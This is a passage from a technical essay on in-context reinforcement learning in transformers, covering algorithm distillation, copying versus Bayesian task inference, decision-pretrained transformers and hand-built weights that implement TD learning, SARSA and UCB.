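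A commenter in the discussion also raised a good question about the simulation account, asking why the model was "so bad at pretending to be bad". A faithful simulation of a slow learner should also be slow, yet the transformer became competent much faster than its source. The commenter suggested that copying a successful episode might be such an easy pattern that it dominates the model's predictions. Another suggestion was that skilled behaviour is more predictable, so any sharpening of the probabilities at test time would favour it, but Laskin and colleagues describe ordinary sampling. The short context could also explain the speed. A window of a few episodes doesn't show how many thousands came before it, so a few direct walks to the goal look like the end of training. The model then predicts another direct walk, which enters the context. One lucky discovery could quickly lead to expert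 behaviour, without the source algorithm's intermediate stages.

### Building copying into the network

Transformers often learn to copy without being designed to. The best-known mechanism is the induction head, which predicts B after A if B followed A earlier in the sequence. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains it as the work of two attention layers. The first adds to each item a record of the item before it. The second finds an earlier item whose record matches the current item, then copies that earlier item.

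In a grid, a mechanism like this could find the last time the agent stood on its current square and repeat the action it took there. The agent would then retrace its path, whether or not that path had led to a reward. The goal-copying rule instead requires finding a reward in the context, reading the coordinates that go with it and working out a direction from the agent's current square. A plain induction head is therefore too simple to implement the rule.

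The n-gram layer described in the previous section builds this kind of pattern matching into the network. The layer's success with few training goals suggests that learning to match patterns is a large part of the difficulty when data are scarce. It doesn't show that a standard transformer only matches patterns, because the rest of the network still turned the matches into actions.

Schmied, Paischer and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer*, built an agent that comes closer to the full rule. It stores its past experience in an external memory. As it acts, it retrieves a stretch of experience that resembles its current situation, favoring episodes that earned high returns, and uses that stretch to choose the next action. In a ten-by-ten Dark Room, the agent came close to optimal performance over 40 episodes on goals it had not seen in training. The same kind of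 transformer without the memory did not improve.

In individual episodes, the agent began by following a retrieved path if it had been successful, and took a different route if it had ended in the wrong place. Over 40 episodes, it visited nearly every square at least once, but it stopped exploring after it found the goal. It explored somewhat better than the rule's wandering agent. In some unsuccessful episodes, though, it walked back and forth between the same few squares until time ran out, a weakness typical of copying. Schmied and colleagues attributed such loops to training on action prediction, which doesn't teach a model how useful an action is. To discourage mere copying, they had removed near-duplicate experiences from the memory during training.

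Retrieval helped much less when the new task differed in more than location. The agent scored 0.65 on its training mazes but 0.4 on new ones. On held-out robot tasks and video games, it often scored higher than the other methods on average, but neither it nor standard algorithm distillation improved from one episode to the next. Schmied and colleagues wrote that it remains unclear how much such agents learn from their context and how much they copy from it. Their results, and the earlier successes on new object positions in Meta-World, are what one would expect if copying accounts for much of the effect, but they also fit a model that has learned to identify tasks from a familiar family.

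Recent work on language models describes an even simpler kind of copying, in which the reward hardly matters. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) had a model repeatedly attempt programming problems and text-based science tasks, with its earlier attempts and their rewards in the context. Its scores rose above those of a model without this record, and they rose almost as much when the researchers reversed the rewards, replaced them with random ones or left them out. In a separate test of six models on programming problems, with the same attempts in the context each time, only 14 of 360 model-problem pairs showed an improvement that depended on correct rewards. Seeing earlier attempts also raised the share of answers that repeated one of them from 16% to 34%, and the increase was at least as large for the worst attempts as for the best.

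A rising curve is therefore possible with almost no learning from reward, at least when a model already has much of the relevant knowledge. Kwon and colleagues found that shuffled or corrupted attempts helped about as much as real ones, as long as they were relevant to the task. This explanation doesn't fit the grid experiments. A transformer's weights can't contain the position of a newly chosen goal, and an agent that starts with an empty context and ignores its rewards can't tell the goal from any other square. The models that succeeded in Dark Room must have used the reward at least as much as the goal-copying rule does.

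## Is the model only working out which task it faces?

A transformer could make fuller use of rewards than the goal-copying rule does and still not have learned a general way to learn. Each reward, and each empty square, helps identify which task from a familiar family the model faces. Ma and colleagues argue mathematically that algorithm distillation produces a model that uses its context to identify the task. The algebra is correct, but its implications depend on how much of the source algorithm's experience is in the transformer's context.

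### An average over possible tasks

Let ρ(M) be the probability of drawing task M for a training run, and let x be a history up to some moment. The training loss is lowest when the model's probability for each action a equals the share of cases in which a follows x in the training records, P(a|x). Several tasks can produce the same history, so Ma and colleagues split this share by task:

P(a|x) = Σ_M P(M|x) P(a|x, M)

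Here P(a|x, M) is the probability that the source algorithm takes action a after history x when the task is M. The other factor, P(M|x), is the posterior probability of the task, which depends on how common the task is and how well it explains the history. By Bayes' rule,

P(M|x) = ρ(M) P(x|M) / Σ_M′ ρ(M′) P(x|M′)

For example, suppose that, given the history, there is a 75% chance that the goal is on the left and a 25% chance that it is on the right. If the source algorithm moves left 80% of the time when the goal is on the left and 20% of the time when it is on the right, the ideal predictor assigns "left" a probability of 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2, or 65%. Ma and colleagues conclude that the model implicitly infers the task and then acts as the source algorithm would on that task. They call this a posterior sampling policy.

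The example contains an odd assumption, however. The source algorithm doesn't know where the goal is. If the history x is all the experience it has had, it can't move left more often just because the goal happens to be on the left. Ma and colleagues themselves define a reinforcement learning algorithm as a function φ from the history to action probabilities, and the task isn't one of its inputs. P(a|x, M) is therefore the same number, φ(a|x), for every task. Since the posterior probabilities sum to one, the average collapses:

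P(a|x) = φ(a|x) Σ_M P(M|x) = φ(a|x)

The ideal predictor is then the source algorithm itself, so it needs to identify the task only to the extent that the source algorithm does.

Lin, Bai and Mei (2023), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, reach the same result in a more general framework. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a transformer trained to predict an expert's actions from a record of experience comes to imitate the expert's average behaviour given that record. In algorithm distillation the expert is the source algorithm, which chooses its actions from the record alone, so this average is the same as the algorithm's own behaviour.

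The inference account has the same problem even when the source algorithm makes random choices. A neural network starts from random weights, which the transformer is never given, so an ideal predictor would have to estimate their effects from the agent's behaviour. But those weights are chosen independently of the goal's position, and once the full history is known, learning that position would give no further information about them.

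The collapse applies only to a model that achieves the lowest possible loss, which a trained transformer may not do, and only to histories that could occur in training. It also concerns only the model's outputs, so a network could match the source algorithm's action probabilities through a quite different computation.

### What the transformer cannot see

The navigation experiments did not meet the condition for the collapse. The transformer's context window held a few episodes from histories that could run to thousands, so most of the experience behind the recorded agent's behaviour was missing from it.

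Suppose a window from Dark Room starts late in training, and the agent immediately walks three squares up and two to the right. It learned the goal's location in earlier episodes, which are now outside the window. For this window, P(a|x, M) depends on the task, because an agent with a different goal would have learned a different route. The average over tasks therefore no longer simplifies, and a good predictor has to infer the goal from the window's contents.

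Incomplete records can hide experience, just as a short context can. In the main grid experiments, each record follows one actor, which improves partly because of experience in the other 99 actors' records. In the single-actor experiment, the records include only every tenth episode, but the agent learned from all of them.

These are also the two settings in which Laskin and colleagues reported that the transformer learned faster than its source algorithm. Hidden experience can explain why it learned faster in both.

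With 100 actors, each episode in a record corresponds to about 100 episodes of shared experience. An actor may start walking straight to the goal soon after first finding it, because the others have found it many times. The transformer is therefore trained on records in which one reward is followed by rapid improvement. In a new room, it has only its own experience, but it can improve similarly fast after its first reward, because that reward identifies the goal and the training records show how a well-informed agent behaves once it knows the goal. Skipping episodes has a similar effect, because the model learns to predict an agent with ten times as much experience as the context shows and has to fill the gap with what it learned in training about the task family.

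If nothing were hidden, the ideal predictor would learn exactly as fast as the source algorithm. The reported speed is therefore weak evidence that the transformer found a better way to learn from the same data. Attributing the speed to hidden information is an inference from the published set-up, and the experiments do not separate this explanation from other causes. A transformer might also outperform its source by copying it imperfectly, for instance by smoothing out the source's random mistakes.

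Knowledge of the task family can replace experience only if a little evidence is enough to identify the task. In Dark Room, a single reward identifies it. But if one slot machine pays out 50% of the time and another 55%, an agent with a hundredth of the usual number of pulls would often choose the worse one, however many similar pairs it had seen in training.

### When a model's own actions mislead it

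Hidden experience can also cause a model to draw false conclusions from its own behaviour. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) analyses this problem in sequence models that act.

Suppose the goal is equally likely to be on the left or the right. The recorded agents know where it is, though the records don't show how they learned this, and they move towards it 90% of the time. A model trained on these records should at first give each direction a probability of 50%. If it happens to go left, it then predicts another move to the left with a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, because in the training records a first move to the left means a 90% chance that the goal is on the left. The model is now much more likely to continue left, even though it chose its first move at random and has received no information about the room.

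Ortega and colleagues call such errors delusions. The remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, so that the model updates on what the environment returns after an action but infers nothing from the choice of action. For training, they propose letting the model follow its own choices while an expert supplies the correct action at each point.

With a complete learning history, the problem disappears. The probability of a history under a given task is the product of the probabilities of the source algorithm's actions and of the environment's responses. If the source algorithm acts only on the visible history, its action probabilities are the same under every task and cancel out of Bayes' rule. That leaves only the observations and rewards as evidence about the task.

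Expert distillation is the opposite extreme, because its training data leaves out the entire learning process. An expert's first step already reveals something about the goal, so a model trained on experts also treats its own first steps as strong evidence about the goal. This fits its failure in Dark Room, where it stayed close to the behaviour in its context. Algorithm distillation with short windows lies between these extremes. Its training data includes early episodes in which the agent walked the wrong way, so a model can learn to give more weight to rewards than to confident walking.

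Records made by adding gradually decreasing noise to an expert's actions also belong on this scale. The program that produced them had access to the goal from the start, so its actions would still depend on the task even if the transformer received the whole record as input. Task inference is therefore a good description of the ideal predictor of such records.

### Training a model to infer the task

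In the decision-pretrained transformer, the dependence on the task is deliberate. Lee, Xie and colleagues introduced it in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They draw a task τ, collect experiences D in it as context, choose a state s, and train the transformer to predict the best action a* in that state. The context can come from an agent acting at random, but the label comes from an optimal policy for the task. The loss sums −log M_θ(a*|s, Dⱼ) over contexts of increasing length, where Dⱼ is the first j steps of D and M_θ is the transformer's probability for the action.

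The best action depends on facts that the context may not reveal, so the average over tasks remains:

P(a*|s, D) = Σ_τ P(τ|D) π*_τ(a*|s)

Here π*_τ is the optimal policy for task τ. Suppose that, given the context of a bandit problem, the first machine has a 70% chance of being best and the second has a 30% chance. The ideal model assigns those same probabilities to the two actions. If it samples its action, it behaves exactly like Thompson sampling, which draws one possible task from the posterior and takes the best action for it. The model therefore explores while it is uncertain, without having seen an example of exploration. On bandits with five machines, the model that Lee and colleagues trained performed about as well as Thompson sampling and UCB.

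In a grid, the agent also has to stick to one guess about the goal for several steps. If it drew a new possible goal at every step, it might go up, then down, then up again. The theorem that Lee and colleagues prove therefore covers a modified model, which also receives the states and actions from the current episode. An upward first step raises the probability the model assigns to goals further up, so the agent tends to keep going towards them. Treating the agent's own actions as evidence is useful here because it keeps the agent to one sampled task until the episode ends. The experience then joins the main context, where the choice of actions no longer counts as evidence. The version used in the experiments omits this modification, so it only approximates posterior sampling in tasks with several steps.

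The theorem assumes that the transformer fits its training distribution exactly and that the contexts are "compliant", meaning that each action depends only on the state and the experience so far, with no other knowledge of the task. The same condition makes the average collapse in algorithm distillation, but not for a decision-pretrained transformer, because its labels still depend on the task. Instead, contexts from random wandering, Thompson sampling or an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm would all lead to the same ideal model, provided they cover the same possible experiences.

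In a ten-by-ten Dark Room, Lee and colleagues trained on 80 goals and tested on the other 20. Given random behaviour with an average return of 1.1, their model achieved 61.5. Algorithm distillation improved less when given random behaviour. They attributed this to its being trained to predict a better policy than the one it sees, but not necessarily the best one. Their version of algorithm distillation predicted actions 100 episodes ahead, because this worked better in Dark Room than predicting 10 or 50 ahead. Predicting that far ahead skips a great deal of experience, which fits the explanation of speed given above.

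Task inference can involve more than locating a goal. In another test, the goal stayed in one corner but the effects of the five actions were shuffled, so the agent had to discover which action moved it in which direction. On 20 held-out arrangements, the model matched the optimal return when given 100 steps of experience. When it had to collect its own experience, it became nearly optimal after about one episode.

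A model that infers tasks can also surpass the algorithm that produced its contexts. Lee and colleagues trained one on bandits with ten machines whose average payouts depended on two hidden numbers, so pulling one machine gave information about the others. The contexts came from a form of Thompson sampling that didn't use this connection. The trained model was faster because it had learned the connection from its training tasks, and it came close to an algorithm that had been given the connection in advance.

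In practice, decision-pretrained transformers are not exact posterior samplers. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, tested two properties that any exact posterior sampler must have. The first is that if payouts don't depend on when a machine is pulled, reordering the pulls in the context leaves the action probabilities unchanged. The second, called the martingale property, is that if the model gives a machine a probability of 60%, the probabilities it gives that machine after many imagined continuations, generated from its own predictions, also average 60%.

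The models violated the first property in all three kinds of bandit, even when their performance closely followed Thompson sampling. Chen and colleagues could test the second only on versions that also predict rewards, and those violated it too. One of these versions learned to predict the next action and reward in recordings of Thompson sampling, much as in algorithm distillation. An ideal copy of Thompson sampling would have passed both tests. The violations remained even in models built to ignore the order of the pulls. These results show that similar performance does not establish that a network carries out the computation in the theorem. They don't show that posterior sampling is a poor approximation, because a statistical test can detect quite small deviations.

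### The reversed bandit

The original paper's strongest evidence against mere task recognition comes from bandits with ten machines. Reward was concentrated on odd-numbered machines 95% of the time in training and on even-numbered machines 95% of the time in testing, yet the transformer distilled from UCB nearly matched UCB on the test bandits.

Laskin and colleagues gave the same test to RL², which trains a network directly for reward. It did well on the original distribution but failed on the reversed one. Expert distillation did poorly on both, though it beat random guessing on the original. Moeini and colleagues call algorithm distillation's success on this test the field's first remarkable generalisation outside the training distribution. They contrast it with earlier agents, which may have worked by identifying a similar training task and acting as if they were in it.

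The result fits the collapse well. UCB treats odd and even machines alike, so the reversal wouldn't affect a faithful copy. If the context held all 100 pulls, the transformer had all the information UCB had, and the ideal predictor would be UCB. Exploiting the odd-even pattern would have increased RL²'s reward in training, so the two methods differed as their training objectives would lead one to expect.

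But an agent that infers tasks could also recover from the reversal. About 5% of the training tasks favoured even machines, so the test tasks were unusual but not new. Suppose that exactly one machine is good and pays out 90% of the time, while the others pay out 10% of the time. Each of the five even machines has a prior probability of 1% of being the good one, or odds of 1 to 99. A payout is nine times as likely from the good machine as from a bad one, so each rewarded pull of a machine multiplies its odds by nine. After three rewarded pulls in a row on the same even machine, the odds are 729 to 99, a probability of about 88%.

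The agent would lose only a little time before trying the even machines. If it pulled every odd machine twice without reward, which takes ten of its 100 pulls, the probability that the good machine was even would rise from 5% to about 81%. So an agent that infers tasks from a badly mistaken prior could still score close to UCB overall.

RL² shows that a trained network can fail to make this recovery. Reversed tasks were rare in its training, so doing well on them added little to its total reward. This failure makes algorithm distillation's success more informative than the calculation alone would suggest, but the test still doesn't require the model to handle a kind of task that was absent from its training.

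The order of the first few pulls would be more informative than the total score. UCB normally tries each machine once before comparing them, whereas an agent using the training prior would try the odd-numbered ones first. *Agentic In-Context Learning* generalizes this idea by searching for histories on which candidate algorithms would act differently, and it fixes the set of histories before examining the transformer. If every two candidates are more than twice as far apart as the transformer is from one of them, that candidate must be the closest to the transformer. This identifies the best description among the candidates but does not establish which algorithm the network runs.

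### How many tasks are enough?

A model that had only memorised its training tasks should fail on new ones. In Key-to-Door, models trained on 18 or fewer tasks did fail, but the best models were trained on 1,212 and 2,424 tasks, only about 18% and 37% of those possible.

These larger numbers rule out the crudest form of task inference, in which the model considers only the key-and-door pairs it saw in training. The 1,212 training tasks are spread over 81 key positions, so each key position appears with only about 15 different door positions. A model limited to those pairs would find the key in a new task and then search for the door in the wrong places. To do well on new pairs, the model must at least have learned that the two positions vary separately. If it infers the task, it considers nearly every task in the family.

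Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) examined this change more precisely using in-context regression. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, they trained transformers to predict y from x after seeing up to 16 example pairs. In each task, y was wᵀx plus noise, where w was a hidden vector of eight numbers. They controlled how many different vectors appeared in training.

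The model can be compared with two ideal predictors. One has the list of training vectors and averages them, weighting each in proportion to exp(−E/2σ²), where E is the vector's total squared error on the examples so far and σ² is the variance of the noise. The other is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that estimates w as (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy, where X and y hold the examples. It is the best predictor when w can be any vector drawn from a normal distribution.

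With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the first predictor and did badly on new tasks. As the number of tasks grew, it moved towards ridge regression. The main change came between roughly 16,000 and 33,000 tasks (2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵). More training on the same tasks moved the model towards the memorised list below that threshold and towards ridge regression above it. For a smaller transformer, with four layers and 64-dimensional embeddings like the one in the original algorithm distillation experiments, the threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. That number can't be applied to Key-to-Door, because the threshold also depends on the problem and the details of training.

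This is surprising because the predictor that memorises the list of training tasks has a lower training loss, so above the threshold the transformers generalised by falling short of the best solution to their training problem. Raventós and colleagues also compared them with a predictor whose list entries were blurred by the best possible amount, and the transformers still did better on new tasks. Imprecise memory of the training tasks therefore isn't enough to explain the result. Proofs about the ideal predictor, including the proof that it reduces to the source algorithm, can be a poor guide to what a network learns from limited data.

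Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the change as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. A memorised list of tasks fits the training data slightly better than a general rule, but it becomes more complex with every task added, while the rule stays the same size. They found the same two kinds of predictor in regression, in classification, and in estimating the mix of coloured balls in an urn. Their model of the trade-off, which has three free parameters, predicted the transformers' outputs throughout training almost perfectly without using the transformers' weights.

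It also explains why a network can learn the general rule and then lose it. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, studied this in small transformers trained on random sequences with ten possible states. Each sequence was generated from one of a fixed set of tables of transition probabilities. With few tables, the network memorised them. With an intermediate number, it first learned to estimate transitions from the sequence itself, then switched to identifying a memorised table after longer training. Their results suggest a second threshold in the number of tables, above which the network kept the general method indefinitely. An algorithm distillation model could in principle lose its ability to handle new tasks in the same way, so the length of training matters as well as the number of tasks.

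The variety of training tasks matters as well as their number. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) trained 480 models while varying both the number of tasks and the range of angles they came from. Models trained on many tasks from a narrow range could do well within that range and badly outside it. Training on more goals in the same grid may therefore help a model with the remaining squares without preparing it for a different kind of problem. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) gives cases, in both theory and experiments, where a model trained with the right variety can handle tasks that had zero probability in training. Exact inference from the training distribution could never favour such a task, because no amount of evidence can raise a probability of zero.

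### When inference and learning are the same

The distinction between inferring a task and learning to solve it partly disappears when there are enough possible tasks. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) argued in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* that a network with memory, trained well enough across a family of tasks, will approach the Bayes-optimal solution for that family. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, using prediction and bandit problems with known optimal solutions. Their recurrent networks behaved almost identically to the optimal agents, and the internal states of the two corresponded closely enough that each could approximately simulate the other.

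Those networks learned to predict outcomes or to maximise reward, so the optimal solution was their training target. Algorithm distillation instead trains a model to imitate a source algorithm, and if that algorithm explores badly, an accurate copy will too. A Bayes-optimal agent in Dark Room would plan a route through unvisited squares, but the imitation loss trains the model to do this only if the recorded agents do.

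A single slot machine shows how inference can also be learning. Suppose that its payout probability could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely beforehand. After s payouts in n pulls, Bayesian inference gives an expected payout of

m = (s + 1)/(n + 2)

If the next pull gives a reward r of 0 or 1, the new estimate is

m + (r − m)/(n + 3)

This second formula is a standard learning rule. It moves the estimate towards the latest reward by a fraction of the error, and the fraction shrinks with more experience. A program that applies it is both inferring which of infinitely many machines it faces and learning the value of an action. Both descriptions refer to the same arithmetic, so no experiment on the program's behaviour could distinguish them. Ridge regression is likewise both a learning method and Bayesian inference about w.

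The descriptions imply different behavior when the prior contains only a short list of tasks. An agent that assumes every machine pays out either 20% or 80% of the time can decide between them after a few pulls. On a machine that pays out 50% of the time, it would never settle on the right value, while the running estimate would approach 50%. Wurgaft and colleagues accordingly treat both of their predictors as Bayesian and distinguish them by their priors. Saying that a model is "only" inferring the task is therefore a claim about how narrow its prior is.

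Gibson and colleagues disabled individual connections in a transformer and traced separate circuits for generalising and for identifying a memorised table. The first circuit looked up what had followed earlier occurrences of the current state. The second combined evidence from the whole sequence into an internal representation of the table, which the network used to adjust its later layers. But they also showed that the second kind of circuit can generalise optimally under some conditions, so even perfect generalisation wouldn't show which mechanism a network uses.

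Tasks in Dark Room differ only in which of 81 squares is the goal. An agent that rules out empty squares and then returns to the goal has inferred the task, which is all there is to learn in this environment. Finding out whether its network could learn anything else would require testing it on a task outside those 81.

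## Can a transformer's layers carry out a reinforcement learning algorithm?

If an algorithm distillation model is running a reinforcement learning algorithm, its layers must do what an ordinary learner does by changing its weights. Researchers have studied this possibility by choosing a transformer's weights by hand and proving that the resulting network behaves like a known algorithm. Such a proof shows that suitable weights exist, but training might never reach them. Even if training can reach them, a given model may have learned something else that predicts its data equally well, and only studying that model can show which it learned.

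### One update per layer

The best-understood case is temporal-difference learning, or TD, a standard way to estimate how much reward each state leads to. When the agent moves from state s to state s′ and receives reward r, TD changes its estimate V(s) as follows:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

α is the step size, and the bracket is the TD error, the difference between the old estimate and what the agent has just learned. The estimate for the next state stands in for all future rewards, so the agent can learn from each step before the episode ends.

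In *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024) found weights that make each layer of a transformer perform one temporal difference (TD) update, using all the steps in its context at once. They used linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, so attention scores can be negative and needn't sum to one. The input has one column for each step of experience. Column i contains a vector φᵢ describing the state, the vector for the next state multiplied by the discount factor γ, and the reward. A final column describes the state the network should evaluate.

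Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025), in *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result in a simple form. After l layers, the network's estimate for a state with features φ is wₗᵀφ, where w₀ = 0 and

wₗ₊₁ = wₗ + Σᵢ (Rᵢ₊₁ + γwₗᵀφᵢ₊₁ − wₗᵀφᵢ) φᵢ

The original version also divides the sum by the number of steps and lets each layer scale its own update.

The network updates the slot in each column that initially holds the reward, and never stores w explicitly. Each layer uses attention weights that compare states to add the discounted change in the next state's estimated value to this slot and subtract the change in the estimated value of the column's own state. After each layer, the slot therefore holds the remaining TD error for that step. The same slot in the final column accumulates the negative of the value estimate.

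For example, suppose state A leads to state B without reward, and B ends the episode with a reward of 1. The discount is 0.9, each state has its own feature, and both value estimates start at 0. In the first layer, the error for B is 1, and the error for A is 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 because B's estimate is still 0. After this layer, B's estimate is 1 and A's is 0. In the second layer, the error for A is 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 and the error for B is 1 − 1 = 0, so A's estimate rises to 0.9 and B's stays at 1. Both estimates are now correct, so further layers don't change them.

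Wang, Blaser and colleagues tested a 15-layer transformer with such weights on 300 random tasks that differed in their states, transitions, rewards and policies. Its estimates became more accurate as the context grew. The network used the same weights for every task, so it couldn't have stored the answers in advance.

*Beyond Linear Attention* (2026) also gives a construction for ordinary transformers, which use softmax attention. The construction weights each step's error by how closely the step's starting state matches the state being evaluated. Xie, Chen and colleagues prove that the estimates improve with depth if nearly all of each state's attention goes to steps that began in that state. The share must exceed (1 + γ)/2, which is 95% when the discount factor γ is 0.9.

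### How far ahead the layers can look

In the example, the reward affected B after one layer and A after two. In a longer chain, it would spread back by one state per layer. If r lists the average reward observed in each state and P the observed frequencies of moving between states, a suitably averaged form of TD gives these values after L updates:

r + γPr + (γP)²r + … + (γP)ᴸ⁻¹r

A four-layer model running this construction therefore looks only four steps ahead in one pass, which can leave a large error. Wang, Chandra and Zhang prove, for an idealised version, that the error after L layers is at most γᴸ times the largest true value, where γ is the discount factor. With a discount of 0.9, this bound is 66% of the largest true value after four layers and 4% after thirty.

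In Dark Room, 40 of the 81 possible goals are more than four steps from the centre. For any of these goals, the centre's value would still be zero after four layers. If the goal were in a corner, the squares next to the centre would also have a value of zero, so the agent couldn't use the values to choose its first move. But DeepMind's four-layer transformers came close to optimal in this room, so they probably didn't rely on this construction alone. Looking up the goal's coordinates in the context, as the goal-copying rule does, doesn't require this chain of updates.

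The limit is weaker when states share features. If the features are coordinates, for instance, raising the value of one square also raises the values of others. A different construction could in principle also cover more steps by combining pairs of steps into two-step jumps, then pairs of those into four-step jumps, so that three such rounds would cover eight steps.

A transformer also keeps the results of its earlier computation, and its layers can read them when it processes a new step. But each layer can read only the results of the layers below it, so the top layer's results at one step are unavailable at the next. A chain of dependent calculations therefore cannot be longer than the number of layers, however long the context is.

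The network can go beyond this limit only by feeding its output back in as input, and the only output an algorithm distillation model feeds back is its actions. In Dark Room, each action is a choice among five moves, so it can carry at most log₂(5), or about 2.3 bits, which is very little space for a table of values.

Even a single layer can do many updates if it has room to write down intermediate results. In *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought*, Xie, Chandra and colleagues (2026) analyse a one-layer transformer that performs a TD update, writes the new w into an extra column at the end of its input, and repeats. They prove that the error shrinks by a constant factor with each reasoning step until it reaches a floor roughly proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of steps of experience. This gives a precise reason why intermediate reasoning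 can help. However, each column holds a vector of exact numbers, while a language model that reasons in text has to express its intermediate results in words.

The context can be much smaller than in these constructions. Zhao, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Transformer Context Compression for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the values after L updates depend only on the vectors r, γPr, (γP)²r and so on. L columns are therefore enough, and fewer will do if some of these vectors are combinations of the others. In a test with 24 states, 2,000 steps of experience and 30 updates, 12 columns could replace the original 2,000, and the stored data shrank from 383 kilobytes to 2.5. The transformer does this compression itself, though the construction assumes that the experience includes every state. A model could therefore run TD without rereading its whole history if it had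 somewhere to keep the summary.

### From estimating values to choosing actions

All of these networks estimate how good a fixed policy is, but a reinforcement learner also has to improve its policy. *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (Liang and Lai, 2026) extends the constructions to two methods that improve the policy. SARSA applies TD to the value of each action in each state and favours the actions with the highest values. Actor-critic methods keep a separate set of parameters for the policy and use TD errors to decide which actions to make more likely.

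Liang and Lai found weights with which one layer of linear attention performs an update of either kind. The layer takes recent experience and the learner's current parameters as input and outputs new parameters. The transformer computes only this update. A separate program stores the parameters, turns them into a policy, chooses actions, handles exploration, and runs the network again after another 20 steps of experience. For actor-critic, the program also supplies a precomputed vector that shows how to make each action more likely. When Liang and Lai supplied raw features instead, the trained layer no longer recovered the exact policy update.

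Other constructions also choose actions. Lin and colleagues, who showed in theory that an ideal distilled model behaves like its source, constructed transformers that approximate Thompson sampling, LinUCB and UCB-VI. LinUCB extends UCB to bandits whose payouts depend on known features. UCB-VI plans with an estimated model of the environment and adds a bonus for uncertain actions. Wang, Chandra and Zhang object that the weights in these constructions are overly complicated and that there is no evidence that training can find them.

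The most general theorem comes from Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, the study of agentic in-context learning whose distilled transformers came up earlier. They describe a learner as an internal state, a rule for updating it after each action and result, and a rule for turning it into action probabilities. In UCB, the state is the number of pulls and the total payout for each machine. In Q-learning, it is the table of action values and the agent's current situation.

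For any such learner and any tolerance ε, the theorem guarantees a transformer with fixed weights whose action probabilities are within ε of the learner's after every possible history. This distance is measured by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Small differences can add up when an agent acts on its own, because a different action leads to different experience. Wu and colleagues prove that if a run's total score lies between 0 and B, the expected scores after H turns differ by at most BHε.

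The theorem assumes a number of turns fixed in advance, finitely many actions, and bounded encodings of states and results. It also assumes that small changes in the learner's state don't produce disproportionately large changes in its updates or decisions. A learner that always takes the highest-scoring action breaks this condition, so the theorem applies to a softened version that gives the other actions some probability.

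In the general proof, the transformer needs about one layer per turn. The first layer computes the learner's state at the first turn, the second layer uses this to compute the next state, and so on. If the state depends only on sums over past steps, three layers are enough for any fixed number of turns, since attention can add up the whole record at once. UCB meets this condition because its pull counts and total rewards are sums. Bayesian inference meets it when the pieces of evidence are independent given the task, because their log-likelihoods add. Q-learning generally doesn't, because each update uses values that earlier updates have changed.

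DeepMind's four-layer transformer is therefore deep enough for UCB. But it can't have run A3C in the way the proof describes, because the proof keeps the learner's whole state in the vector for a single item of the sequence. A3C's state includes tens of thousands of network weights, and DeepMind's transformer had only 64 numbers per item. It might still have learned a much more compact procedure with similar behaviour.

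The theorem's generality also limits its use as evidence. A softened version of the goal-copying rule, whose state is the place where the agent last found a reward, would also meet the conditions, and so could an agent that keeps a probability for each of the 81 goals. The theorem answers the objection that a transformer couldn't run a reinforcement learning algorithm, but it doesn't make running one a more likely explanation of the DeepMind results than the others.

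### Does training find these weights?

Wang, Blaser and colleagues trained transformers on many random tasks, adjusting the weights only to improve the value estimates. The weights settled into the same pattern as the hand-built weights that implement temporal difference (TD) learning. This surprised the researchers because they had also proved that such transformers could implement other methods of evaluating a policy. To explain the result, they proved that once the weights enter a certain set that includes the TD solution, training keeps them there on average. The proof covers only a single layer and doesn't show that training reaches that set.

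Wang, Chandra and Zhang studied deeper networks that reuse the same weights in every layer. They proved that the TD weights reach the lowest possible training loss as the number of layers grows without limit. Their proof fixes many of the weights at zero and assumes that the input lists every state with the exact average of the states that follow it, which an agent normally doesn't know. Even if the TD weights give the lowest possible loss, training may not find them, since other weights may give equally good values.

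Their experiments are more encouraging. They trained 30-layer networks on 20,000 random tasks each and repeated this 20 times. The average of the final weights matched the TD pattern apart from some noise. The same pattern appeared when they trained on the total rewards that followed each state, without any TD updates, so the networks had not just copied the algorithm that trained them.

In 2026, Xie, Chen and colleagues proved a similar result about the lowest loss for softmax attention, and Xie, Chandra and colleagues proved one for reasoning steps as the number of steps grows. Xie, Chandra and colleagues also trained a one-layer network on 5,000 random tasks, with 16 reasoning steps on each. Every weight was free to change, but only those in the predicted pattern grew large.

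Liang and Lai prove that training converges to the right weights, but only if it starts close enough to them. Their proof assumes linear attention, sufficiently varied training tasks, and an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Zhao and colleagues prove convergence from any starting point, but for a substitute training objective defined on combinations of the attention weights.

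In practice, Liang and Lai's training worked from random starting values, with the weights outside the relevant blocks set to zero. They used 5,000 random tasks with nine states and four actions each. After training, the relevant weights matched the theoretical ones to three decimal places in cosine similarity, a measure of whether two vectors point in the same direction. On 100 new tasks, the trained networks' returns closely tracked those of the SARSA and actor-critic algorithms they had learned from. The SARSA network also found the shortest safe path in a cliff-walking task unlike its training tasks. A network with a single head of softmax attention performed worse than the original algorithm.

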